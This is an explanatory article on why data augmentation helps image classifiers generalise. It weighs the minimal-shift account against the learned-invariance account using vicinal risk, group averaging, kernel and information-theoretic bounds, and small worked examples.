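# Why data augmentation helps: learned invariance or small distribution shift

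## What are the two explanations of why data augmentation helps?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on randomly altered versions of its training examples. For example, a photograph of a cat may be mirrored, cropped, rotated, recoloured or blended with another photograph. The technique is standard in image classification, where it usually raises accuracy on images the model has not seen. Engineers also use it in speech recognition and language processing.

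Researchers do not agree on why data augmentation helps. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms as "poorly understood". One long-standing explanation is that a good augmentation produces examples close to the original data, so it works like a larger dataset. A rival explanation is that a good augmentation trains the model to ignore changes that do not matter to the task, even if the altered examples look odd. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and used small image classifiers.

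### Training on a finite sample

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as an image, and returns a label. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong the answer is when the correct label is $y$. The engineer wants the loss to be low on average over everything the classifier might meet. That average is the expected risk,

$$R(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y),$$

where $P$ is the distribution that inputs and labels come from. Nobody knows $P$. Training therefore minimises the average loss over the $n$ examples at hand, the empirical risk:

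$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) trained a network with 60 million adjustable parameters on 1.3 million images. A model with that many parameters can fit accidental details of individual photographs as well as the features that mark a class. It then overfits, meaning that its training error falls while its test error, the error on examples held back from training, stays high.

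Part of the trouble is that the empirical risk treats the world as if it contained only those $n$ exact images. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, studied a remedy: replace each training point with a small distribution around it, its vicinity, and average the loss over that. The vicinal risk is

$$R_{\text{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x).$$

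Here $P_{x_i}$ is the distribution of altered versions of $x_i$, all of which keep the label $y_i$. If $P_{x_i}$ puts all its probability on $x_i$ itself, the formula becomes the empirical risk. If the alteration is a mirror flip with probability one half, the integral for each image is the average of the loss on the image and the loss on its mirror image.

Training code usually estimates the integral by sampling rather than computing it exactly. Dynamic augmentation, the usual kind, alters an example afresh each time the code draws it, so over many passes the model trains on many points in the example's vicinity. Static augmentation alters each example once, before training starts, so the number of distinct examples stays the same.

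### A flip, a crop and a blend

A three-by-three image is enough to show the main operations. Let 0 be black and 8 be white, and let the image $x$ show an arrowhead that points left:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&8\\ 0&8&8\\ 0&0&8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{flip}(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 8&0&0\\ 8&8&0\\ 8&0&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{crop}(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 0&8&0\\ 8&8&0\\ 0&8&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

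The flip reverses each row. The crop adds a border of black pixels and then cuts out a three-by-three window at a random position. Here, the crop moves the arrowhead one pixel to the left and removes the empty first column. Both are transformation-based augmentations, which alter one example and keep its label.

Mixing-based augmentation combines two or more examples into one. Blending the arrowhead in equal parts with a vertical bar gives

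$$\tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&8\\ 0&8&8\\ 0&0&8 \end{pmatrix} + \tfrac12 \begin{pmatrix} 0&8&0\\ 0&8&0\\ 0&8&0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0&4&4\\ 0&8&4\\ 0&4&4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the label becomes half "arrowhead" and half "bar". This method is MixUp. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and FMix does the same with irregular blobs. Mixing fits the vicinal scheme too: *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space* (2020) sets out MixUp and the addition of random noise in one notation. The vicinity is a strange one, though. It stretches from each training example towards every other, and the label changes along the way.

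A few image datasets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. CINIC-10 is a drop-in replacement for CIFAR-10 with about 200,000 images. *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2022) uses it because it is large enough to compare augmented images with real extra ones. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with common corruptions, such as noise and blur, and is used to test how well models perform on worse images than those they trained on.

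### The minimal-shift account

A distribution shift is a difference between two data distributions, here usually the clean data (the examples before augmentation) and the augmented data. The size of the shift depends on how it is measured. One can compare pixel values or image statistics, or count how many more mistakes a reference model trained only on clean data makes on augmented images than on clean ones, a measure called affinity.

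On the minimal-shift account, good augmentations change the data distribution as little as possible. If the altered images could have come from $P$, the engineer has in effect collected more data, which reduces overfitting. Otherwise, the network trains on a different problem from the one it will face. *Affinity and Diversity* (Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to speech-recognition research from 1992, in which engineers mapped recordings of one speaker onto the acoustic features of another. They justified this by saying that "the transformed reference data is now extremely close to the original data".

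Two later algorithms, *Fast AutoAugment* (Lim et al., 2019) and *Faster AutoAugment* (Hataya et al., 2019), apply this idea by searching for combinations of transformations that minimise the distance between augmented and clean data. *Data Augmentation Revisited* (Zhuoxun He, Lingxi Xie et al., 2019) describes a trade-off in which stronger alterations yield more augmented images but widen the gap between the augmented and clean distributions. It lists MixUp among the methods with an especially wide gap, and reports that finishing training on clean data can help.

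Work on synthetic data uses the same reasoning. In *On the Reliability of Generative Augmentation*, Abeykoon, Muia and Goldstein (2026) studied tables of data in which some classes have few examples, and used generative models to create more. They proved a limit on how much adding the generated rows can change the risk of any given classifier. The limit depends on the share of generated rows and on the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data (roughly, how far one must move the points of one distribution to obtain the other). In their experiments, one generator consistently came closer to the real data than the other, but this did not reliably produce a better classifier. Older methods that simply oversample the rare class often performed just as well.

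That outcome isn't very surprising, because the theorem only limits how much the synthetic data can distort the training objective and doesn't guarantee improvement. An exact copy of the training set is at distance zero from the original and adds nothing. So a small distribution shift can't by itself explain why augmentation helps, and the explanation also has to require that the altered examples be new.

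Even researchers who explain augmentation by distribution shift haven't settled how close the augmented data should be to the original data. *Learning-State-Aware Dynamic Generative Data Augmentation on Small-Scale Datasets* (2026) compares ways of generating extra pictures of pets, using FID, a standard score for how much two sets of images differ. Pasting the animal onto another background gave the lowest score, and regenerating the whole picture gave a much higher one. The best accuracy came from a third method, which alters the animal and background separately and then fuses them with an image generator. The paper suggests that "an appropriate distribution gap may benefit downstream performance". The pasted pictures also looked unnatural despite their low FID, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single measure of shift.

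### The invariance account

A model is invariant to a transformation $T$ if its output stays the same when $T$ is applied to the input, so that $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. The invariance is useful if $T$ does not change the correct answer, which depends on the task as well as the transformation. Mirroring the image above is harmless if the classifier separates arrowheads from bars, but it makes the label wrong if the classifier separates left-pointing from right-pointing arrowheads.

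On the invariance account, an augmentation is good if it trains useful invariances into the model, however large the distribution shift. *Vicinal Risk Minimization* already contains this idea. Chapelle and colleagues observed that an engineer who shifts or rotates the characters in a handwriting dataset builds chosen invariances into the system, which extends the vicinity of each example in the direction of the invariance. Their formula fits both accounts, since one can judge a vicinity by how well it approximates $P$ or by the directions in which it extends. They also noted that a poor approximation of $P$ can still give good results if the model's class of functions is suitably small, so the vicinity does not strictly need to be realistic.

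Marcu and Prügel-Bennett (2022) are the strongest recent advocates of the invariance explanation. *On the Effects of Artificial Data Modification* starts with a difficulty for the minimal-shift account, which is that mixing-based methods produce pictures no camera would take and yet yield strong classifiers. They think researchers should study which invariance a shift introduces and how that invariance interacts with the problem. They grant that the modified data must keep some similarity to the original, but say similarity is "far from being the objective".

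*How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) describes the usual view of invariance, in which training makes a network's internal responses to altered views of the same image similar. The paper cautions that this similarity does not determine how the network's responses to clean images change, and test accuracy usually depends on clean images. This limitation matters most for strong augmentations such as heavy random noise, where the training images lie outside the distribution on which the model has to perform.

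### Two meanings of "reducing distribution shift"

Two different claims pass under the same phrase, and papers on augmentation do not always keep them apart. One is that augmented data should stay near the training data. The other is that augmentation should bring the training data nearer to the data that the model will meet at test time. If $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions, the claims are

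$$D(P_{\text{aug}}, P_{\text{train}}) \text{ is small} \qquad \text{and} \qquad D(P_{\text{aug}}, P_{\text{test}}) < D(P_{\text{train}}, P_{\text{test}}).$$

Staying near the training data and approaching the test data can conflict. Suppose that every training photograph has an average brightness of 5, and that the camera used after training produces photographs with an average brightness of 8. Brightening the training set by 3 moves it a distance of 3 from the original data and closes the gap to the test data completely. This augmentation is poor if the goal is to stay near the training data, but ideal if the goal is to approach the test data.

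*Using Voice Transformations to Create Additional Training Talkers for Word Spotting* (Chang and Lippmann, 1994) is an early and clear case of using augmentation to bring the training data closer to the test data. Speech recognisers of the time worked well for most people but badly for a few whose voices were unlike those in the training set. Recording more unusual speakers was expensive, so Chang and Lippmann transformed the voices they had into artificial talkers, to go beyond the range that the training data covered. Even the 1992 remark about "extremely close" data is ambiguous on this point, since the engineers had moved the recordings away from the person who made them and towards the person the system was meant to serve.

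The distinction is easy to miss on an ordinary benchmark, where training and test images come from the same source and augmentation has no gap between the two distributions to close. Augmentation can still fill holes left by a finite sample. *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* (2022) treats this as the aim of augmentation, but warns that badly chosen transformations introduce a bias that outweighs the benefit. The distinction matters on a test set of corrupted images like CIFAR-10-C, where an augmentation that blurs its images may do well by moving away from the clean data. From here on, "the minimal-shift account" refers to the claim about staying near the training data.

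### Where the accounts predict different results

Crossing the size of the shift with the usefulness of the invariance gives four cases.

| | Useful invariance (the correct answer survives the change) | Useless invariance (the change alters or destroys the correct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| **Small shift** | Mirroring photographs of cats and trucks. Both accounts predict a gain. | Mirroring arrowheads when the task is to tell left from right. Minimal-shift account: a gain, or at least no harm. Invariance account: harm. |
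| **Large shift** | Covering a square patch of each photograph, a method named Cutout. Minimal-shift account: harm. Invariance account: a gain. | Blanking out the whole photograph and keeping its label. Both accounts predict harm. |

Only the augmentations in the top-right and bottom-left cells can be used to distinguish between the two accounts. Mirrored photographs, the most familiar example of augmentation, are almost useless for this because both accounts predict that they help.

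Some well-known augmentations already fall in the bottom-left cell. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite Cutout, MixUp and SpecAugment, which masks parts of a speech signal, as unrealistic distortions that still improve accuracy substantially. These results count against the minimal-shift account if the shift is large by the measure in use, but a defender of the account can always look for another measure.

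The top-right cell raises a harder question about how to measure the shift. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of left-pointing and right-pointing arrowheads, and each picture is flipped with probability one half but keeps its label. The distribution of pictures stays the same, but each picture now appears equally often under both labels, so no classifier can learn the task. If the measure compares only pictures, the shift is zero and the minimal-shift account is badly wrong about this case. If it compares pairs of picture and label, the shift is large and the account is right, but the measure now contains the information about which changes alter the answer, which is most of what the invariance account asserts.

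The invariance account also has a weakness. It is unfalsifiable if "useful" only means "improved accuracy in the experiment", so researchers have to decide from the task which invariances are useful before they train a model. Even then, the account doesn't predict how much a given invariance will help. An upside-down truck is still a truck, so invariance to turning pictures upside down counts as useful, but it may help little if the classifier is never given an upside-down truck.

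The accounts also differ on what happens when two augmentations shift the data by the same amount. The minimal-shift account predicts similar results, while on the invariance account one may help and the other hurt. The two accounts can be combined. In *The geometry of invariant learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) derive a single bound in which small transformations keep the data faithful but do little to prevent overfitting, and large ones do the reverse.

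Either account must also explain the benefit better than three alternatives that rely on neither closeness nor invariance. The first is diversity. Altered copies increase the number of distinct examples, and a more varied set is harder to memorise (Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measure diversity by the model's final training loss). The second is regularisation, a loose term for anything that discourages overfitting. Li and colleagues argue that a crop which removes the tail of an aeroplane forces the network to learn the nose as well, so that it can later recognise aeroplanes that show only one of the two. The third is gradient noise. A network learns in small steps, each computed from a random batch of examples, and random alterations make those steps more variable late in training. Geiping and colleagues connect this variability with flat minima, which are parameter settings where small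 disturbances barely raise the loss. Many researchers associate flat minima with lower test error. A random rotation simultaneously changes the distribution, trains an invariance, increases the number of distinct examples and adds gradient noise, so a rise in accuracy does not by itself identify the cause.

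## What does theory say invariance gains and shift costs?

In an experiment, a random rotation changes several things at once, but a theorist can hold most of them fixed and calculate the effect of the rest. Theorists usually assume that the transformations have a simple algebraic structure, then work out how averaging over them during training affects the error. Averaging removes some of the noise that comes from having few examples, but it adds a systematic error if the transformed data differ from the real data in a way that matters to the task.

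### Groups, orbits and averaged losses

A set of transformations is a group if applying two members in a row is the same as applying a single member, one member (the identity) leaves the input unchanged, and every member can be undone by a member of the set. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. So do the identity and the mirror flip, because flipping twice restores the picture. Crops don't, because no transformation can restore the pixels that a crop removes.

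The orbit of an input $x$ is the set of everything the group can turn it into, $Gx = \{gx : g \in G\}$. The orbit of a photograph under quarter turns usually contains four pictures. The orbit of the left-pointing arrowhead from the previous section under mirroring contains that arrowhead and the right-pointing one. Every input belongs to exactly one orbit, so the orbits divide all possible inputs into sets that don't overlap.

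The orbit-averaged loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $(x, y)$ is its average loss over transformed versions of the example:

$$\bar\ell(\theta; x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\big[\ell(\theta; gx, y)\big],$$

where $g$ is a random member of the group. This is the integral inside the vicinal risk, with the orbit as the vicinity. Dynamic augmentation minimises it because the gradient of the loss at a randomly transformed example equals, on average, the gradient of the orbit-averaged loss. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, build their theory on this observation.

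### Why averaging lowers variance

Chen and colleagues start with exact invariance, where the pair $(gX, Y)$ has the same distribution as $(X, Y)$ for every $g$ in the group. This condition is demanding. If the group contains rotations, tilted and upside-down photographs must occur as often as upright ones, with labels distributed in the same way. Augmentation then causes no distribution shift and the invariance is useful, so results in this setting can't be used to decide between the two accounts of augmentation. They do show how much a useful invariance helps when there is no shift.

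Let $f(X)$ be any number that depends on the data, such as a loss or an estimate, and let $\bar f(X)$ be its average over the orbit of $X$. Under exact invariance one can draw $X$ in two stages, by first drawing an orbit and then drawing a point on it. The variance of $f$ splits accordingly:

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) = \operatorname{Var} \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\operatorname{Var}_g f(gX)\big].$$

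The last term is the variance within orbits. Averaging removes it and leaves the mean of $f$ unchanged. Suppose two equally common orbits contain two pictures each, with losses of 1 and 3 in one orbit and 5 and 7 in the other. The four losses have mean 4 and variance 5. The orbit averages are 2 and 6, which also have mean 4, but their variance is 4, lower by the variance of 1 within each orbit.

An estimator that averages over orbits therefore has the same bias as the original and at most the same variance, so its mean squared error can't be higher. Chen and colleagues prove similar results for models that minimise a loss. For example, they show that averaging the loss over orbits never increases Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise.

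The size of the gain depends on how much the gradient of the loss varies along an orbit. If the gradient is the same for a picture and all its transformed versions, augmentation gains nothing, as happens when every model near the best one already has the symmetry. When a trainer can use only a few transformations per example, the ones that change the gradient most help more. This is consistent with the minimal-shift account, because under exact invariance individual examples can move a long way while the distribution stays the same. The distance an example moves is therefore a poor guide to the harm done.

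The gains can be large. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues estimated the mean of a 100-dimensional Gaussian variable whose distribution stayed the same when the order of its coordinates was reversed. Averaging over both orders cut the squared error per coordinate from about 1 to about 0.5. Larger groups of transformations can reduce the error much more. For a linear regression with $p$ uncorrelated, equally scaled inputs that are all interchangeable, averaging the fitted coefficients over every ordering of the inputs divides the squared error by $p$.

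### The bias from approximate invariance

Photographs are only approximately symmetric, because people tend to hold cameras upright. Without exact invariance, averaging over orbits can change the mean of $f$ as well as its variance. Chen and colleagues bound the change by a Wasserstein distance:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\bar f(X) - \mathbb{E} f(X)\,\big| \le \mathbb{E}_g\, W_1\big(f(gX),\, f(X)\big).$$

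The distance on the right compares values of $f$, not the pictures themselves, so a transformation may change every pixel and still add no bias, as long as the distribution of $f$ stays the same. Averaging reduces the estimator's squared error by the variance within orbits. It may also raise or lower the error by an amount that shrinks to zero as the distance does.

They also bound the error of a trained model. This bound uses the distance between $gX$ and $X$, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. It looks more like the minimal-shift account, since it penalises any movement of the input distribution. It is also more pessimistic, because it allows for the loss changing at its fastest rate in exactly the direction the data moved.

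As the number of examples $n$ grows, the variance that averaging removes shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, while the square of this bias stays the same. So once the dataset is large enough, a fixed violation of the symmetry adds more error than averaging removes (a later section covers experiments on dataset size).

The theory doesn't cover every kind of augmentation. Chen and colleagues call random noise, masked patches and MixUp "fundamentally different" from what they study, because these methods smooth the data instead of exploiting a symmetry, and adding noise always changes a distribution, if only slightly. The two accounts differ most on these augmentations. A later section covers theories of MixUp.

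### A worked example: swapping two coordinates

We can calculate the trade-off in a simple case. Suppose each sample is a pair $(X_1, X_2)$ of independent numbers with variance 1, whose means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ differ by $d$. The task is to estimate $\mu_1$ from $n$ samples. Without augmentation, the natural estimate is the average of the first coordinates, $\bar X_1$, which is unbiased and has expected squared error $1/n$.

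Now add a swapped copy $(X_2, X_1)$ of every sample. The average first coordinate in the enlarged dataset is $(\bar X_1 + \bar X_2)/2$. Its variance is

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac1n + \tfrac1n\right) = \tfrac{1}{2n},$$

which is half the original variance. Its expected value is $(\mu_1 + \mu_2)/2$, which misses $\mu_1$ by $d/2$. The squared error is the variance plus the squared bias:

$$\frac{1}{2n} + \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

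This is below $1/n$ only if $d^2 < 2/n$. With 50 samples, swapping helps if $d$ is below 0.2. With 5,000 samples, $d$ has to be below 0.02.

| Samples $n$ | Difference in means $d$ | Squared error without swapping | Squared error with swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0125 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
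| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |

At $d = 0.1$, the same augmentation cuts the error by more than a third with 50 samples but makes it 13 times larger with 5,000.

In this example $d$ determines both how far the data shift and how wrong the assumed invariance is, so the example doesn't separate the two accounts, but two variations on it do. First, if we add 1,000 to the second coordinate of every sample instead of swapping, the distribution moves far but the estimate of $\mu_1$ doesn't change. Second, if the two means are equal and we replace each swapped copy $(X_2, X_1)$ with $(X_2, 1000)$, the copies look nothing like real samples. The average first coordinate is still $(\bar X_1 + \bar X_2)/2$, though, so the squared error still halves. A shift does harm here only through its effect on the estimate, which fits the bound above, where the distance is between values of $f$.

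### Augmentation as a penalty on varying outputs

In *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2018) studied kernel classifiers, which compute a fixed set of features $\phi(x)$ from the input and classify it using a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(x)$. They showed that training such a classifier on augmented data is approximately the same as ordinary training that averages each example's features over its altered versions and penalizes the variance of the classifier's output across those versions.

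For the squared loss, the split is exact. Suppose the correct output is 1, and the classifier gives 0.6 on a picture and 1.0 on its mirror image. The average squared loss is $(0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08$. This is the sum of the squared loss of the average output, $(1 - 0.8)^2 = 0.04$, and the variance of the two outputs, which is also 0.04. Training can reduce the first term by moving the average output closer to 1. It can reduce the variance by making the two outputs more alike, so the variance acts as a penalty that pushes the classifier towards invariance. Dao and colleagues conclude that augmentation induces invariance and reduces the complexity of the model.

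For the squared and logistic losses, the penalty doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same whether or not the transformation preserves the correct answer. If the task is to tell left-pointing arrowheads from right-pointing ones, augmenting with mirror images penalises the difference in output that the classifier needs. The approximation also assumes that the transformations don't change the features much, so it is less reliable for drastic ones.

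The same paper models augmentation as a random walk that starts at a training example, applies one random transformation after another, and sometimes jumps back to a training example. If the jumps are frequent compared with the transformations, the augmented data stay close to the original data. The augmented distribution becomes more distorted as the transformations become more frequent. The rate of return to unaltered examples therefore controls the shift, and it also matters in the next result.

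### A bound with three terms

In a February 2026 paper, Bouyahia and colleagues drop the requirement that the data be exactly symmetric and account for distribution shift separately. They study the generalisation gap, defined here as the expected loss on new clean data minus the average loss on the augmented training examples. Training uses a sample $S$ of $n$ examples and applies $k$ random transformations to each. $E$ denotes the transformations drawn, $W$ the parameters of the trained model, $P$ the clean distribution and $P_{\text{aug}}$ the augmented one.

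The proof breaks the gap into three steps. It goes from the loss on clean data to the loss on augmented data, then from all possible augmented data to the training examples under every transformation, and finally from every transformation to the $k$ actually drawn. Bounding each step separately gives

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sigma\left(\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{aug}})} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,I(S;W)} + \frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}\,I_i(E;W)}\right).$$

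The constant $\sigma$ limits how widely the loss can vary. For a loss between 0 and 1, one can take $\sigma = \tfrac12$.

**The shift term** contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the clean data from the augmented data,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{aug}}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\ln\frac{P(z)}{P_{\text{aug}}(z)}\right].$$

The divergence measures how much more probable clean examples are under the clean distribution than under the augmented one, averaged over clean examples only. It is therefore large when augmentation makes clean examples rare, no matter how natural or strange the augmented examples look.

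This has a simple consequence for training that leaves some examples alone. Suppose each example stays unaltered with probability $p$, and let $Q$ be the distribution of the altered ones. Then $P_{\text{aug}} = pP + (1-p)Q$, so the augmented distribution gives every clean example at least $p$ times its original probability. The ratio inside the logarithm is at most $1/p$, and hence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{aug}}) \le \ln\frac1p,$$

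no matter what $Q$ is. If half the examples stay unaltered, the divergence can't exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A related case is a training objective that adds $\gamma$ times the loss on altered examples to the loss on clean ones. As *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* points out for its own method, a fixed $\gamma$ amounts to leaving an example unaltered with probability $1/(1+\gamma)$. The limit on the divergence is then $\ln(1+\gamma)$.

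Two augmentations can reach this limit, and so have the same shift term, but have very different effects. The mirroring from the previous section flipped arrowheads with probability one half and kept their labels, which made the task impossible to learn. Its KL divergence over pairs of picture and label is exactly $\ln 2$. Covering a corner of each picture with probability one half, in a colour that never occurs in the clean data, also gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, but the label is still correct as long as the arrowhead stays visible.

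**The sample term** contains the mutual information between the training sample and the trained model, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. This mutual information is zero if the parameters don't depend on the sample, and large if the model has memorised its examples. If training can only choose among 1,000 candidate models, it is at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$. With 5,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the sample term then adds at most about 0.026 to the bound. Bouyahia and colleagues prove that averaging over orbits can't increase the information the model contains about an individual example, but their proof assumes that the clean distribution is exactly invariant.

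**The transformation term** measures how much the trained model reveals about which random transformations it was trained on. It tends to shrink as the number of transformations per example grows. A small value seems to be weaker evidence of learned invariance than the paper suggests. If training applies every member of the group to every example, the transformations are not random, so the term is zero even if the network's output still changes under them.

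Without augmentation, the shift and transformation terms are both zero, and the bound reduces to an older one for ordinary training. Augmentation can therefore tighten the bound only by lowering the sample term. The shift term can only loosen the bound, and it is zero when the data is unaltered. The previous section described the same difficulty with the minimal-shift account.

### The group diameter

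To relate the bound to the strength of an augmentation, Bouyahia and colleagues define the group diameter. It is the average distance that a random transformation moves an example, for the example that moves furthest:

$$\Delta_G = \sup_z\, \mathbb{E}_g\,[\,d(z, gz)\,].$$

A mirror flip moves the arrowhead as far as it can move any three-by-three picture with pixel values from 0 to 8. Six pixels change by 8 each, so the Euclidean distance between the arrowhead and its mirror image is $\sqrt{6 \times 64} \approx 19.6$. If the flip happens with probability one half, the group diameter is about 9.8.

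The shift term is small when the diameter is small, provided that the density of the data changes smoothly along each orbit. If that density changes at a rate of at most $L$, and the augmented density is at least $c$ everywhere, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{aug}}) \le \frac{L\,\Delta_G}{c}.$$

If the data are exactly invariant, the density is constant along orbits, so $L = 0$ and the shift is zero whatever the diameter. For real photographs the bound is probably very loose, because almost all possible arrangements of pixels look like static, so $c$ would have to be tiny.

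The transformation term also has an upper bound that grows with the diameter, if small movements of a training example cause only small changes in the distribution of trained models. The paper gives no explicit formula for the sample term. It argues informally that wider transformations force the model to discard more detail about each example, which should reduce memorisation. The paper describes a trade-off in which small diameters preserve the data and large ones prevent overfitting, but it supports the costs with proofs and the benefit with a less complete argument.

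Pixel distance is also a crude measure of strength. The crop in the previous section moved the arrowhead one pixel to the left, which also changed six pixels by 8 each. A one-pixel move and a complete reversal of direction are therefore the same Euclidean distance from the original image.

### Tests on MNIST and FashionMNIST

Bouyahia and colleagues tested a per-example version of their bound. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). They rotated each picture by up to $10s$ degrees and moved it by up to a fraction $s$ of its width and height, where $s$ is a single strength setting. They made ten altered versions of each picture, trained for 20 passes over the data, and typically averaged results over five random seeds.

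Neither the KL divergence nor the mutual information has a formula for real images, so the researchers had to estimate both with additional networks. For the divergence, they trained a classifier to tell clean images from augmented ones and converted its confidence into an estimate. For the mutual information, they used a neural estimator that approximates it from below.

The estimated bound rose with augmentation strength on both datasets and closely followed the measured generalisation gap. The KL term made up most of the bound, while the mutual-information terms stayed relatively stable. This is decent evidence that the shift term captures a real effect, but it supports only that half of the trade-off. If the bound rises steadily with strength, it is lowest with no augmentation, and the information terms would have to fall noticeably for the benefit of augmentation to show.

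The plotted curve is not a guaranteed limit on the gap, because the upper bound is calculated with a value that approximates mutual information from below. The measure of shift may also be misleading. A classifier that separates clean from rotated pictures may be detecting slight blur from the rotation, which would count as shift even if it made no difference to recognising a digit or a shoe.

### A small gap doesn't mean a low test error

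Even a perfectly tight bound on the generalisation gap would leave the test error open, since

$$\text{test loss} = \text{training loss} + \text{gap}.$$

A model that ignores the image and gives each of ten classes a probability of one tenth has a cross-entropy loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on both the training and test sets. Its generalization gap is therefore zero, even though it is useless as a classifier.

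Augmentation complicates this definition further because the training loss is computed on altered examples. Suppose a network trained on clean data has a training loss of 0.05 and a test loss of 0.40, so its gap is 0.35. With strong augmentation, the training loss might rise to 0.70 and the test loss fall to 0.30. The gap is now −0.40, which is larger in absolute value even though the augmented network does better on the test data.

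In a Gaussian example from the same paper, a learner augments its data by adding random noise to the samples, then averages them to estimate the mean. Stronger noise reduces memorisation, so the estimate contains less information about any one sample and the sample term falls. But noise of any strength makes the estimate worse than it would be without augmentation, because it adds variance and no information about the mean.

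### When altered examples should count for less

Most training code treats an altered example exactly like an original. The coordinate example shows that this can be wasteful. Suppose training swaps the coordinates with probability $q$, so that over many passes the estimate of $\mu_1$ becomes $(1-q)\bar X_1 + q\bar X_2$. Its squared error is

$$\frac{(1-q)^2 + q^2}{n} + q^2 d^2,$$

which is lowest at $q = 1/(2 + nd^2)$, where it equals $(1-q)/n$. With 50 samples and $d = 0.2$, adding one swapped copy of every sample brought no gain. Swapping only a quarter of the time cuts the error from 0.020 to 0.015. With 5,000 samples and the same $d$, the best rate is about one swap in 200, and the gain is about half a percent. In this example a small enough share of swapped data always helps a little, but the right share depends on $d$, which the engineer doesn't know.

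This is one reason to adjust the weight of transformed examples during training, as *Automatic Data Augmentation via Invariance-Constrained Learning* does. Its method sets a limit on the loss over these examples and raises or lowers their weight to meet it. The paper argues that the degree of invariance should depend only on the problem, whereas the weight needed to reach it also depends on the sample size, the network and the training algorithm.

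Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) reach a more general conclusion in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*. PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory studies how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy with high probability, whatever the data distribution. Shao et al. assume throughout that the transformations preserve the correct label, so the invariance is always useful in the sense of the previous section. The outcome then depends on which classifiers the learner can choose from.

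Augmentation helps in the most favourable case, where some available classifier is correct on all the original data and all their transformed versions. Suppose a flexible class of models can label $N$ upright pictures and their rotations by 90, 180 and 270 degrees in any way. Invariance to these rotations reduces the number of labels to determine from $4N$ to $N$.

Even so, ordinary augmented training isn't the best possible method. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from −10 to 10 except zero, and changing the sign never changes the label. Every available classifier labels all the negative numbers "no" and exactly five of the positive ones "yes". If one of these classifiers is correct on both the data and their sign-flipped versions, every positive number that occurs in the data must be labeled "no", like its negative. A learner could work this out without seeing any examples. Augmented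 training instead picks a classifier that fits the examples so far, and this classifier still labels five numbers "yes", so it will be wrong if any of them turn up later.

Augmentation can do active harm when some classifier is perfect on the original data but none is perfect on the transformed data as well. Shao and colleagues illustrate this setting with the inputs 1 and 2, which both have the label 0, and a transformation that flips the sign. Extending their example slightly, let the learner choose between two classifiers:

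- Classifier A answers 0 on positive numbers and 1 on negative numbers. It makes no mistakes on the original data, but gets both −1 and −2 wrong.
- Classifier B answers 1 on the number 2 and 0 on everything else. It gets one of the two original inputs wrong, but both of the negative ones right.

Once the learner has seen both inputs, training on the original data picks A, which has no errors. On the augmented data, A makes two mistakes out of four and B makes only one, so augmented training picks B. The learner is then wrong on half of the data it will face, even though every augmented label was correct. To avoid this, it has to keep track of which examples are original. Shao and colleagues prove that a learner that ignores this distinction can't always achieve the best accuracy, both in this setting and when no classifier fits even the original data.

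This is a problem for a simple version of the invariance account, in which any label-preserving transformation should help or at least do no harm. The model must also be able to learn the invariance without losing accuracy on clean data. Large neural networks can usually fit their original training examples and many altered copies, so they may be closer to the favourable case than small models are. The guarantees also cover the worst possible data distribution, and photographs may be much easier to learn from. Still, the result fits the earlier report that finishing training on clean data can help, since a network trained that way treats original and altered examples differently.

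## Does the size of the shift predict which augmentations work?

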